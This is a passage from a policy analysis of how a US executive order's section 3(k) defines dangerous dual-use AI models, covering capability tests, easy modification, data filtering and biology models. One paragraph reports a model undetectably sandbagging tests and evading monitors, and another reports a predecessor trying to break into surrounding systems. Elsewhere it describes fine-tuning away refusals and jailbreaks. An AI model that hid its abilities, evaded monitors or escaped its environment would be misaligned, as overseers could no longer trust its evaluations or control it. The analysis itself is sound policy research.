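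Tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used for the lower cyber level because new models scored too close to the maximum. It retired a protein test partly because some versions of the model had worked out from the name of a software variable how many correct answers to expect. Any official score for "high performance" would need similar updates.

Under section 3(k), the developer would usually have been the first to judge its own model, and it would have had an interest in the answer. The companies' recent conduct is somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI gave Astra its highest cyber rating and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. But OpenAI both wrote and applied the standard, and a less careful company could have set a higher threshold for that rating. Outsiders can check some of this work. For example, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*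 examines how Anthropic judged the weapons risk of Claude Mythos 5.1.

A capable model may also distort its own test results. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. A model with the third ability on the order's list, evading oversight by deception, could therefore hide the other two. The finding does not mean that Astra deliberately did badly in its real assessments, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules.

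### Why ability is still the right thing to define

Despite these difficulties, ability is still a reasonable basis for a definition. A model that can teach a novice to make a nerve agent is dangerous whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^26 operations to train it, so a definition based on ability can stay the same as training becomes more efficient. Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that compute is "a screen, not a definition of risk".

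Even so, a definition based on ability can become outdated, because danger also depends on defences. A model that can break into the software of 2023 becomes less dangerous as people update their computers, and a new vaccine could reduce the danger from a model that helps with a particular virus. The phrase "serious risk" works quite well here because officials can take defences into account without changing the text, which they couldn't do with a fixed benchmark score.

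A model's abilities should therefore determine whether it counts as a dual-use foundation model, and compute should help decide which developers have to test for those abilities. Section 3(k) and the compute trigger could have worked together in this way if the order had required tests of every model above the trigger and let officials ask for tests of models below it.

### Models that meet the examples in 2026

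In October 2023, the capability clause mostly described possible future models. OpenAI published the first version of its framework that December, "well before" models approached the biological, chemical and cyber abilities the framework now tracks. By late 2026, developers were reporting such abilities in several of their models.

| Model | Weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Limited help to people who otherwise couldn't make them | Not trained specifically for cyber tasks |
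| Claude Opus 5 | Treated as able to help with known weapons, not new ones | Not trained specifically for cyber tasks |
| Claude Mythos 5 | As for Opus 5, but a "much less clear judgment" on new weapons | Far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on exploit development |
| GPT-6 Astra | Below OpenAI's provisional marks for the critical level | Meets OpenAI's critical level |

The weapons column is based on Anthropic's CB (chemical and biological) scale. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 as the ability to "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is very close to the order's first example. A CB-2 model can replace the rare experts on whom new weapons depend, which is a higher standard than section 3(k) sets. Anthropic rates both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 as CB-1, so both meet the capability clause even though they are rated below CB-2.

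Anthropic applies the protections suited to CB-1 without having proved that a novice could succeed with the model's help. That level of evidence is enough for a reporting duty.

Opus 5 has the same biological protections as Opus 4.8, which Vladimir Nesov guessed was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. If he is right, at least one model below the compute trigger probably met the order's weapons example. But Anthropic judges that Sonnet 5 gives limited help to would-be attackers without expertise, so even a good general-purpose model of 2026 may not meet that example.

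OpenAI's results on biology are mixed. Astra scored 48% on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, compared with 36% for the 80th percentile of a group of experts with doctorates. But it did not reach the provisional thresholds for the critical level. On two tests, Astra got the highest scores recorded so far by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. On another, it scored lower than its predecessor.

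The evidence on cyberattacks is much clearer. OpenAI's critical level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. This standard is at least as demanding as the order's example, which doesn't require the targets to be well defended. In expert-led tests, Astra turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system into working attacks. It also scored 100% on a public benchmark, although OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data.

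How the example about human control applies depends on whether "performance" means what a model can do or what it tends to do. In OpenAI's tests with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, while Astra never did. But Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which overseers read for signs of trouble, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to try. The criterion in section 3(k) is performance, so it fits Astra, which was better at hiding, more closely than Sol, although Sol's disobedience may worry an overseer more.

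Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers. De Mooy reports that in June 2026 the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments, so the public has few official results to compare with the companies' claims.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), issued in June 2026, is close to a natural experiment in defining dangerous models by ability alone. It uses a classified cyber test to identify "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, sets the score at which a model is covered. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building qualifies.

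The criterion of high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk sets no minimum for size, training compute or breadth of use. Taken alone, it could cover a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and even a model with 3 billion parameters that can only break into computers. Under Section 3(k), either the smaller model's size or its narrow range of uses would be enough to exclude it.

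But a cyber test measures only one of the dangers in section 3(k), so it would miss a model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at hacking. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic's system cards attribute the cyber skills of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 to general ability. If general ability also drives the other dangers, a cyber score is partial evidence of them. However, Astra reached OpenAI's critical level in cyber but fell short of the company's provisional marks in biology, which is a reason not to rely on cyber scores to measure other dangers.

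The framework that the White House completed in August appears to use a different definition. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". "National security risks" could include biology again. But "state-of-the-art", like the test in Biden's 2024 memorandum, stops covering a dangerous model once better ones appear, and "closed-source" excludes open-weight models whatever they can do. Foreign developers also have little reason to volunteer. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source as saying that companies cooperate to stay in the government's good graces, which China does not care about.

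| Model | Shows a listed danger without modification? | Covered by the June order's cyber test? | Covered by the reported framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No, open-weight |
| Llama 3 70B | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No, open-weight |
| GPT-4 | Probably not | Almost certainly not | No longer state of the art |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Probably not | Probably not | No, open-weight |
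| Evo 2 | Depends on its biological abilities | No | No, open-weight |
| Claude, a 2026 release | Yes, if rated CB-1 | If its cyber score is high enough | If state of the art |

The entries in the cyber column are estimates because the threshold is secret. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. In Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026), a person familiar with the framework summed up its definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

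Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models first. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that further gaps could arise if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

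A vague definition does more harm here than in Biden's order, because being covered may have greater consequences. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company disabled both models for all customers. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such pressure makes the framework voluntary in name only. Commerce imposed the export controls under a separate power, so they don't show what the framework requires. But if companies expect delays for covered models, the case for a broad, loose definition is much weaker than when the main burden was a report.

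The government can define models by ability without keeping the definition secret. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption publicly listed the key lengths that triggered controls, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. OpenAI likewise describes its critical cyber level in two public sentences without releasing a working attack. The government could publish a similar description for each danger, keep the test questions classified, and use compute to tell developers when to expect a review. Section 3(k) named its dangers publicly, but it also needed a published level for each one and someone other than the developer to check the result.

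## Models that could be easily modified

The order does not define "easily" or "modified" in the phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit". A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone else may be able to train it to stop refusing. If enough extra training can make almost any large model dangerous, the clause may cover nearly all of them.

### What counts as easy

Changing a model takes money, skill, data and time, and a change can be easy by one measure and hard by another. An engineer might retrain a model overnight for $50 on documents that took specialists months to collect. That change is easy only for someone who already has the documents.

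Whether an alteration is cheap also depends on what its cost is compared with. GPT-4's training compute would have cost about $14 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used. An alteration costing $1 million is cheap by that standard, but few criminals could afford it.

Because the clause is about serious harm, a sensible test is whether the people likely to cause that harm could modify the model themselves or get a modified version from someone else. With open-weight models, getting one from someone else is often easier. If a modification costs $200,000 and 10,000 people use the result, the cost is $20 per user. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A novice who wants a model without refusals can therefore download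 one.

In the narrow sense, "modified" means having its parameters changed, by fine-tuning or direct editing. A wider reading could include anything that changes what the model does, such as giving it a search engine or a cleverly worded prompt.

The rest of the order favours the narrow meaning. It treats a model as one part of a system, so adding a search engine changes the system but not the model. Section 2(a) of the Federal Register text also calls for AI systems that are "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications", which suggests that a clever prompt counts as misuse rather than modification.

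### Who would make the change

The phrase "could be easily modified" doesn't specify who would do the modifying. The developer can alter its own model most easily, because it has the weights, the training software and the staff. A customer may be able to alter a closed model through a fine-tuning service, in which the developer trains a private copy on the customer's data. Casper and colleagues cite several studies showing how such services can be used to tamper with a model. Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can change them without asking permission.

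The best way to apply the phrase "could be easily modified" is to judge every model as if an outsider held its weights. The order asked companies how they protected their weights, and officials need to know how much damage a theft could do. Counting the developer's own ability to alter a model would cover many closed models whose developers don't want to make them dangerous, while counting only outsiders' ability might exclude a closed model with well-guarded weights.

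### Four cases

The simplest case is a capable model that is modified to stop refusing unsafe requests. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, after testing how an attacker could modify it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that further training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA.

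Researchers argue that this works so well because safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses abilities without removing them, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally. A model whose suppressed abilities are dangerous meets the clause on any reasonable reading of "easily".

A weak model that needs long extra training on specialist data is harder to classify. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing subject for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added after the main training, failed within a few hundred steps.

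*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such training run costs about $50 in rented chips. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. That is roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model originally.

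O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a small obstacle but think good data is a larger one. The research dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the dataset contains only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. They suggest an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and find experts to help.

Even then, the modified model would be about as knowledgeable as the unfiltered version, which wasn't competitive with other models of its size. A model that is still weak after an easy change doesn't satisfy the clause. The clause could cover a leading model that lacks only virology, because the same training might give it a dangerous ability.

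In the third case the weights stay the same, but the model gets tools. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats and gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The models did well, despite never having learned the subject. Giving them the abstracts did not "modify" them in the narrow sense. But the clause also covers performance that a model already "exhibits", and a model that can find dangerous answers in documents and apply them arguably meets that test. Officials should therefore test models with the tools that users normally have.

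They would also have to ask how much the model adds, since a person who can find a paper can often read it without the model's help. Tools also help more in some subjects than in others. In OpenAI's tests, access to the web helped gpt-oss with biology but hardly at all with hacking. Even after training with a browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of hacking attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

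The fourth case is a closed model that outsiders cannot alter, such as a 2026 Claude model without a fine-tuning service. If the model already has a dangerous ability, the word "exhibits" covers it, so it doesn't matter who could modify it. The phrase "could be easily modified" matters only if the model lacks the ability but would gain it with a little training. The definition should then cover the model, because someone who stole it could do that training.

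### Does the clause exclude anything?

The case for over-inclusion can be put as a short argument:

1. A large general-purpose model meets the capability clause if somebody could easily make it dangerous.
2. Somebody could easily make almost any large general-purpose model dangerous.
3. So almost every large general-purpose model meets the clause, which excludes almost nothing.

The logic is sound, and the first premise only restates the definition. Stout (2024) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a research centre's response to the government's study of open weights. Stout wrote that the order had opened a "giant definitional loophole" that could include virtually any useful AI system, but attributed this to the example about evading human control and the breadth of the term "dual-use", not to the words "easily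 modified". The argument from those words depends on whether large models really are so easy to make dangerous.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the best test so far. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but too little money to train such a model from scratch. They played the attacker, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. They removed the model's refusals, then tried to make one version as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

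The biology version improved a lot. It beat OpenAI's o3, a leading closed model at the time, by one point on one of the company's own tests and did worse on the others. It still couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. The hacking version barely improved and stayed behind o3. In OpenAI's more realistic simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints.

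OpenAI's "High" level for biology requires a model to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, which is close to the order's first example. The company judged that o3 was below that level. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below "High" in both biology and hacking. A well-funded expert team apparently couldn't get a large general-purpose model to that level, let alone easily. This is strong evidence against the second premise, at least for the models of 2025.

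Fine-tuning seems to be much better at uncovering abilities a model already has than at creating new ones. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. In hacking, where the original model had never refused the test questions, the extra training added little. Most of the model's failures in hacking were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

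OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring result from the study. A real attacker might also do better than Wallace and colleagues did. They admit that their training data was fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that training the model on the biology texts left out of its original training might have improved its performance more.

The premise is also becoming more plausible. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the "High" level. Once a model has dangerous hidden abilities, removing its refusals is enough to make them usable. But the clause then covers the model because it is dangerous, as the drafters intended. The clause would be over-inclusive if it covered models that stay harmless after any easy change, and OpenAI's study suggests that, properly applied, it leaves those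 out.

The reference models fit this pattern. The last column assumes that officials judge each model as if an outsider had the weights.

| Model | Who can alter it without stealing it? | Could an easy change make it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Anyone | Almost certainly not |
| Llama 3 70B | Anyone | Probably not |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, and customers it allows to fine-tune | Probably not |
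| DeepSeek-V3 | Anyone | Probably not |
| Evo 2 | Anyone | Depends on its biological abilities |
| Claude, a 2026 release | Anthropic, and customers it allows to fine-tune | Already meets the clause if rated CB-1 |

The DeepSeek-V3 entry is based partly on tests by SecureBio. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than a version of DeepSeek's R1, a later and stronger model than V3. But OpenAI didn't fine-tune R1, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with R1.

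### Keeping dangerous material out of training

If fine-tuning mostly brings out information already in a model, a developer can make the model harder to misuse by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a promising way to make open-weight models more resistant to tampering, but notes that filtering large datasets is expensive and prone to mistakes, and can reduce the quality of the data.

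Some of the drawbacks of filtering training data look manageable. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute on filtering. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data, many of them harmless. The models trained on filtered data did no worse on tests of general ability.

More precise filters may work better still. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed only the medical words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. A leading method of erasing knowledge after training was much easier to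 reverse, taking only 1/13 as much text to undo as the word-level filter.

Developers can also combine filtering with training that pushes a model away from a subject, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did with medical knowledge in *DETER*. In a model with 1 billion parameters, reversing the effect took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone.

Filtering only some of the biology text out of a model's training data may not reduce its biology abilities at all. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. It then trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but no such reduction, to stop refusing requests. The two models scored about the same on biology.

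Even a strict filter on training data can be undone quickly if the missing data is easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues tested this on models that learn the patterns in protein sequences, which are too specialised to meet the order's definition. After they removed viral proteins from the training data, restoring the lost performance cost at most $79 in rented chips, even for a model with 3 billion parameters. That took three to six times as much computing as for a model with 650 million parameters, so larger models are harder to restore, but $79 isn't much of a barrier. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also found that attackers may be able to recover a filtered ability by fine-tuning or, without changing the weights, by reading it out of the model's internal signals.

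| Change | Computing cost | Data needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening gpt-oss in biology or hacking | Assumed budget in the millions of dollars | Specialist questions and expert help | Below OpenAI's "High" level |
| Restoring biology to a filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model | About $50 a run | A collection that cost over $200,000, including its tests | At best, about level with a weak unfiltered model |
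| Restoring viral proteins to a 3-billion-parameter protein model | $47 to $79 | Mostly public sequences | Level with the unfiltered model |

The table shows why no single price can define "easily". A rule that set a limit in dollars of computing would treat the second and third changes alike because both are cheap and cost about the same, even though only the second needs data that is hard to get.

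A developer could plausibly use filtering to keep a model from meeting the order's weapons example, but would find it much harder to do so for the other two, hacking and deceiving an overseer. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work well for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text. It may not work for hacking, because attacking a system takes much the same knowledge as defending it. Deceiving an overseer doesn't depend on any separate body of text, so filtering is unlikely to prevent it.

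### Why safeguards don't remove a model from the class

Under the definition's last sentence, a model counts as a dual-use foundation model even if it has "technical safeguards", such as refusals and separate filters that check users' questions and the chatbot's answers.

There are good reasons the definition covered models even if they had safeguards. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the filters off and train the model to stop refusing, and a thief who steals a closed model's weights doesn't get the company's filters. If safeguards exempted a model, a company could also avoid reporting by adding a filter, and officials would have no report from which to judge whether the filter worked. The order instead had companies describe their safety measures in their reports.

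Under this sentence, a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it is already covered. The phrase "easily modified" therefore adds only models that would need to gain some new ability, and OpenAI's experience suggests that cheap training rarely adds much. This further weakens the complaint that the phrase covers nearly every model.

Filtering a model's training data is different from training it to refuse requests. The sentence on safeguards concerns measures that keep users away from "the relevant unsafe capabilities", so it applies to models that have those capabilities, and a model trained on filtered data may not. A developer can therefore stay outside the class by keeping a capability out of the model, as long as nobody can easily put it back, but not by blocking users' access to it. That is a sensible incentive, whether or not the drafters intended it.

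The main objection is that the sentence does not account for how a company offers its model. Two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks if one is a supervised service and the other is a free download. A company that runs a closed model can monitor its users and correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company reversed after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Nobody can recall gpt-oss in the same way, because its weights are free to download. Narayanan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that safety training helps with closed models but less with open ones, because bad actors can fine-tune it away.

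Stout goes further, arguing that scrutinising a system because some users might get past its safeguards would discourage development and do little for public safety. He says companies already have strong reasons to fix such failures, and gives the example of Google, which switched off image generation in its Gemini chatbot after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. But anyone could see those pictures and complain, whereas a user who gets help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet, so the company may never learn about the failure. Rathi and Radford add that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards, have got past even the filters around closed models and took few resources to find.

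Safeguards do reduce risk, but this objection matters much less for a reporting requirement than it would for a licensing law, because the company can explain its safeguards in the report.

### Altered copies

Some critics made the opposite complaint, that the order missed dangerous models made by modifying harmless ones. Narayanan and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning an open model costs far less than the original training and can produce a model that behaves very differently, yet nobody would have to register the new version.

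The rule the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register in September 2024 would not have changed this because, although it counted fine-tuning as training, it kept the threshold of 10^26 operations per run. The run that O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models took about one eight-millionth of that. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, even $5 million of computing would have bought an attacker only about 7 × 10^24 operations, or 1/14 of the threshold.

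The order's interim test counted all the operations used to train a model, so a modified copy of an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations would also have exceeded the threshold. Read literally, the test would have required every company that fine-tuned such a model to file a report. This would have created a lot of paperwork about copies that differed only trivially.

The definition handles easy alterations better. If people can easily make a model dangerous, the original already counts, so its developer has to account for it. This is the most useful effect of the phrase "could be easily modified", because the developer knows about the model before anybody can copy it, and one report on the original is more valuable than thousands of reports on its copies. But this works only if the original is subject to reporting, and in 2023 every open model had been trained with far less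 compute than the reporting threshold.

Expensive modifications create a more serious gap. Suppose a company spends $5 million on computing and two years of expert work to turn a harmless open model into one that excels at virology. That modification isn't easy, so the original model falls outside the definition. The modified model meets the definition because it has the dangerous ability itself, but its training used far too little compute to trigger a report.

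The Commerce Department could have closed this gap when it updated the technical conditions for reporting. It could have required notice from any company that deliberately trains a large model to have one of the listed dangerous capabilities, regardless of how much compute the company uses. Few companies do that, so the burden would have been small, and people who merely remove refusals from an existing model would not have had to report. Criminals would have ignored the rule, but it would still have informed officials about models at legitimate laboratories that criminals might steal.

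## Breadth and the exclusion of specialised biology models

A model trained only on proteins or genomes could be dangerous without any modification. Section 3(k) would probably still exclude it, because a dual-use foundation model must be "trained on broad data" and "applicable across a wide range of contexts".

### Tasks and contexts

The first condition concerns the training data, and the second concerns what people can do with the finished model. A model that meets one usually meets the other, but a spam filter trained on the whole public web would have broad training data and only one use.

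The order defines neither phrase, which leaves room for interpretation in cases such as Evo 2. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training the model on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and many other organisms. A geneticist would call that very broad data. The model can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, help classify variants of a breast-cancer gene, and generate DNA sequences as long as a yeast chromosome. It easily meets the Stanford definition of a foundation model, which requires broad data and adaptability to many downstream tasks.

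The wording of section 3(k) suggests a stricter standard. It uses "tasks" for what a model performs well at, so "contexts" presumably means something wider, such as law, medicine and programming. Evo 2 performs many tasks in one context, and it can't answer a question in English.

One could reasonably argue that some biology models meet the definition, because the reporting conditions for dual-use foundation models include a separate compute threshold for biology models. That threshold would be out of place if no biology model could qualify. But the drafters may have wanted reports on biology models whether or not they met the definition. Evo 2 therefore probably fails the second condition and might fail the first. The other five reference models are general-purpose language models and pass both.

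Requiring breadth makes some sense because nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a general-purpose model, which gives officials a good reason to ask about it. A protein-design program has a known purpose, so rules for its field can deal with it. The order included some such rules, including screening of synthetic DNA and a lower compute threshold for biology models. Excluding specialised biology models from the definition matters only if those measures were inadequate.

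### What biological design tools do

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does, such as blocking a virus or poisoning a cell. Most biological design tools handle one stage of the work. To design a protein that sticks to a chosen target, a researcher might proceed as follows:

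1. A program called RFdiffusion proposes a shape that should fit the target.
2. A second program, ProteinMPNN, proposes a chain of amino acids that should fold into that shape.
3. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 works out the chain's shape independently, as a check.
4. A laboratory makes the most promising candidates and tests them.

Evo 2 works on DNA. It learned by predicting the next letter of a genome, so it can assign a probability *P* to any sequence. To judge a mutation, a researcher calculates

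score = log *P*(mutated sequence) − log *P*(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means the mutated version looks unlike what evolution has preserved, so the mutation is probably harmful to the organism. The model can use the same probabilities to generate new DNA one letter at a time.

A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner and suggest why it failed, whereas a biological design tool returns a molecular shape or sequence, which is useless to someone who can't make the molecule. The main worry about these tools is therefore their use by experts. In a comment submitted to NIST under the order, SecureBio said that tools such as RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN could raise the "ceiling" of harm by helping skilled people create agents more dangerous than natural ones.

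The definition's weapons example mentions only non-experts, but its list of examples is open and could cover a tool that helps experts. The conditions on breadth would still exclude such a tool.

### Evo 2 against each test

The larger version of Evo 2 meets the definition's minimum size, and its training compute is far above the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models. Brixi and colleagues estimate that training it took 2.25 × 10^24 operations, which agrees with the usual rule of thumb.

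The smaller version, Evo 2 7B, has 6.5 billion parameters, rounded up to 7 billion in its name. Its developers trained it on 2.4 trillion letters of DNA. The true parameter count gives 9.4 × 10^22 operations, just below the 10^23 reporting threshold, while the rounded count gives 1.01 × 10^23, just above it. A university laboratory that used the rounded count would have thought it had to report.

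If the order had still been in force, the larger version's developers would have had to submit a full report if compute were the only test. If the model also had to meet the order's definition, they would probably have had to submit only a notification, or nothing.

Under a generous reading of "contexts", Evo 2 would still have to meet the capability clause. Brixi and colleagues trained it without data from any viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The resulting model's scores did not correlate with how well proteins from human viruses work. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from viruses that cause human disease, the results were effectively random.

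As released, Evo 2 doesn't seem to have the most worrying ability. Brixi and colleagues warn that further training on a specific task may get around the exclusion, and the $79 experiments by Maiwald and colleagues on protein models suggest this could be cheap. But a model that predicts viral proteins as well as an unfiltered one might not be able to design a dangerous virus, so it is doubtful that Evo 2 "could be easily modified" in the clause's sense.

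### Which models passed 10^23 operations

In Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* (2024), Nicole Maug and colleagues counted the models affected by the order's compute threshold for biology models. They collected nearly 100 models from research surveys, benchmark rankings and a popular download site, and estimated training compute where they could. The only model trained mainly on biological sequences that exceeded the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 operations. More than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

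xTrimoPGLM came from Tsinghua University and BioMap Research, a Chinese company, so the Commerce Department could hardly have required a report on it. At first, the biology figure therefore applied to no American model that Maug and colleagues had found.

They expected this to change soon, because the compute used for biology models had grown about 9-fold to 10-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a developer using 10^22 operations would reach 10^23 in about a year. But they had fitted a single growth rate to the whole period. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), Villalobos and Atanasov reported that growth had been rapid until 2021 and slower afterwards. A related analysis by Epoch AI allowed the rate to change partway through and estimated recent growth at 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein and DNA language models and 2.2-fold for specialised tools such as AlphaFold.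 At those rates, a tenfold increase takes 21 months for the language models and almost three years for the specialised tools.

There is no good current count of biology models trained with more than 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, including general chatbots, but it has compute estimates for only a small subset and doesn't give the number above 10^23. At least three models trained mainly on biology have passed that threshold, according to Brixi and colleagues, who list xTrimoPGLM, Evo 2 and ESM3. The American company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3 in June 2024, while the order was in force, so the company may have had to report it.

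| Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Passes the size floor? | Wide range of contexts? | Meets the biology trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, larger version | 40.3 billion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 6.5 billion | 9.4 × 10^22 | No | Probably not | No, just below |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
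| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 100 billion | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Galactica-120B | 120 billion | Over 10^23 | Yes | Probably | No, trained mostly on text |
| ProteinMPNN | Under 2 million | Far below 10^23 | No | No | No |

ProteinMPNN falls far short of every test. It has less than 1/5,000 of the parameters needed to meet even the lower version of the size floor. By the usual rule for estimating training compute, a model with 2 million parameters would have to process about 8 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^23 operations. Maug and colleagues' estimates imply that all known protein sequences contain about 1.4 trillion tokens.

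Most biology models are closer in size to ProteinMPNN than to Evo 2. Those in Epoch AI's newer database typically have tens of millions to a few billion parameters. The size floor therefore excludes far more of them than the breadth conditions do. Removing only the breadth conditions would have added just a few of the largest models to the definition, such as Evo 2 and ESM3, and only if they also met the capability clause.

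### Two loopholes in the biology figure

The 10^23 figure applied only to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", and both "primarily" and "sequence" left gaps.

Galactica-120B, a language model from Meta, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large protein and gene databases. Most of its data was text, however, so Maug and colleagues concluded that it probably fell outside the order's 10^23 threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. They also pointed out that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically uses about 10 trillion tokens. Even if that included every known protein sequence, biology would make up only about 14% of the model's data.

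Adding text to a biology model's training data could have brought the model under the definition while removing the developer's duty to report it. Suppose a developer trains a model of Evo 2's size on the same 9.3 trillion letters of DNA plus 10 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Training takes 6 × 40.3 billion × 19.3 trillion, or about 4.7 × 10^24, operations. The model can converse as well as write DNA, so it meets the conditions on breadth. But DNA makes up only 48% of its data. If "primarily" means more than half, the reporting threshold rises from 10^23 to 10^26 operations, which is about 21 times what the training used, so the developer doesn't have to report the model.

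The word "sequence" is a problem because many tools learn from other kinds of data. The most common training source in Epoch AI's newer database is the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures. The third most common is ChEMBL, which developers use to design small molecules such as drugs. Small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in the database, and a program that can design drugs might also design poisons. Section 3(k) lists both chemical and biological weapons, but chemistry models had no lower threshold of their own.

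The Commerce Department could have fixed these problems when it wrote its own reporting conditions. Instead, its proposed rule in the Federal Register left biology models to a separate survey and did not specify the survey's timing or questions. Evo 2's training compute is 44 times lower than the rule's threshold.

Treating biology models separately was sensible. Universities develop most of the published ones, and questions suited to a company training a chatbot, such as whether the model can copy itself, mean little for a program that predicts how proteins fold. But the order's interim thresholds applied only until Commerce set its own conditions. If Commerce had finished the general rule before the survey, biology models might have had no reporting duty in between.

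### Laboratory skill and the scale of harm

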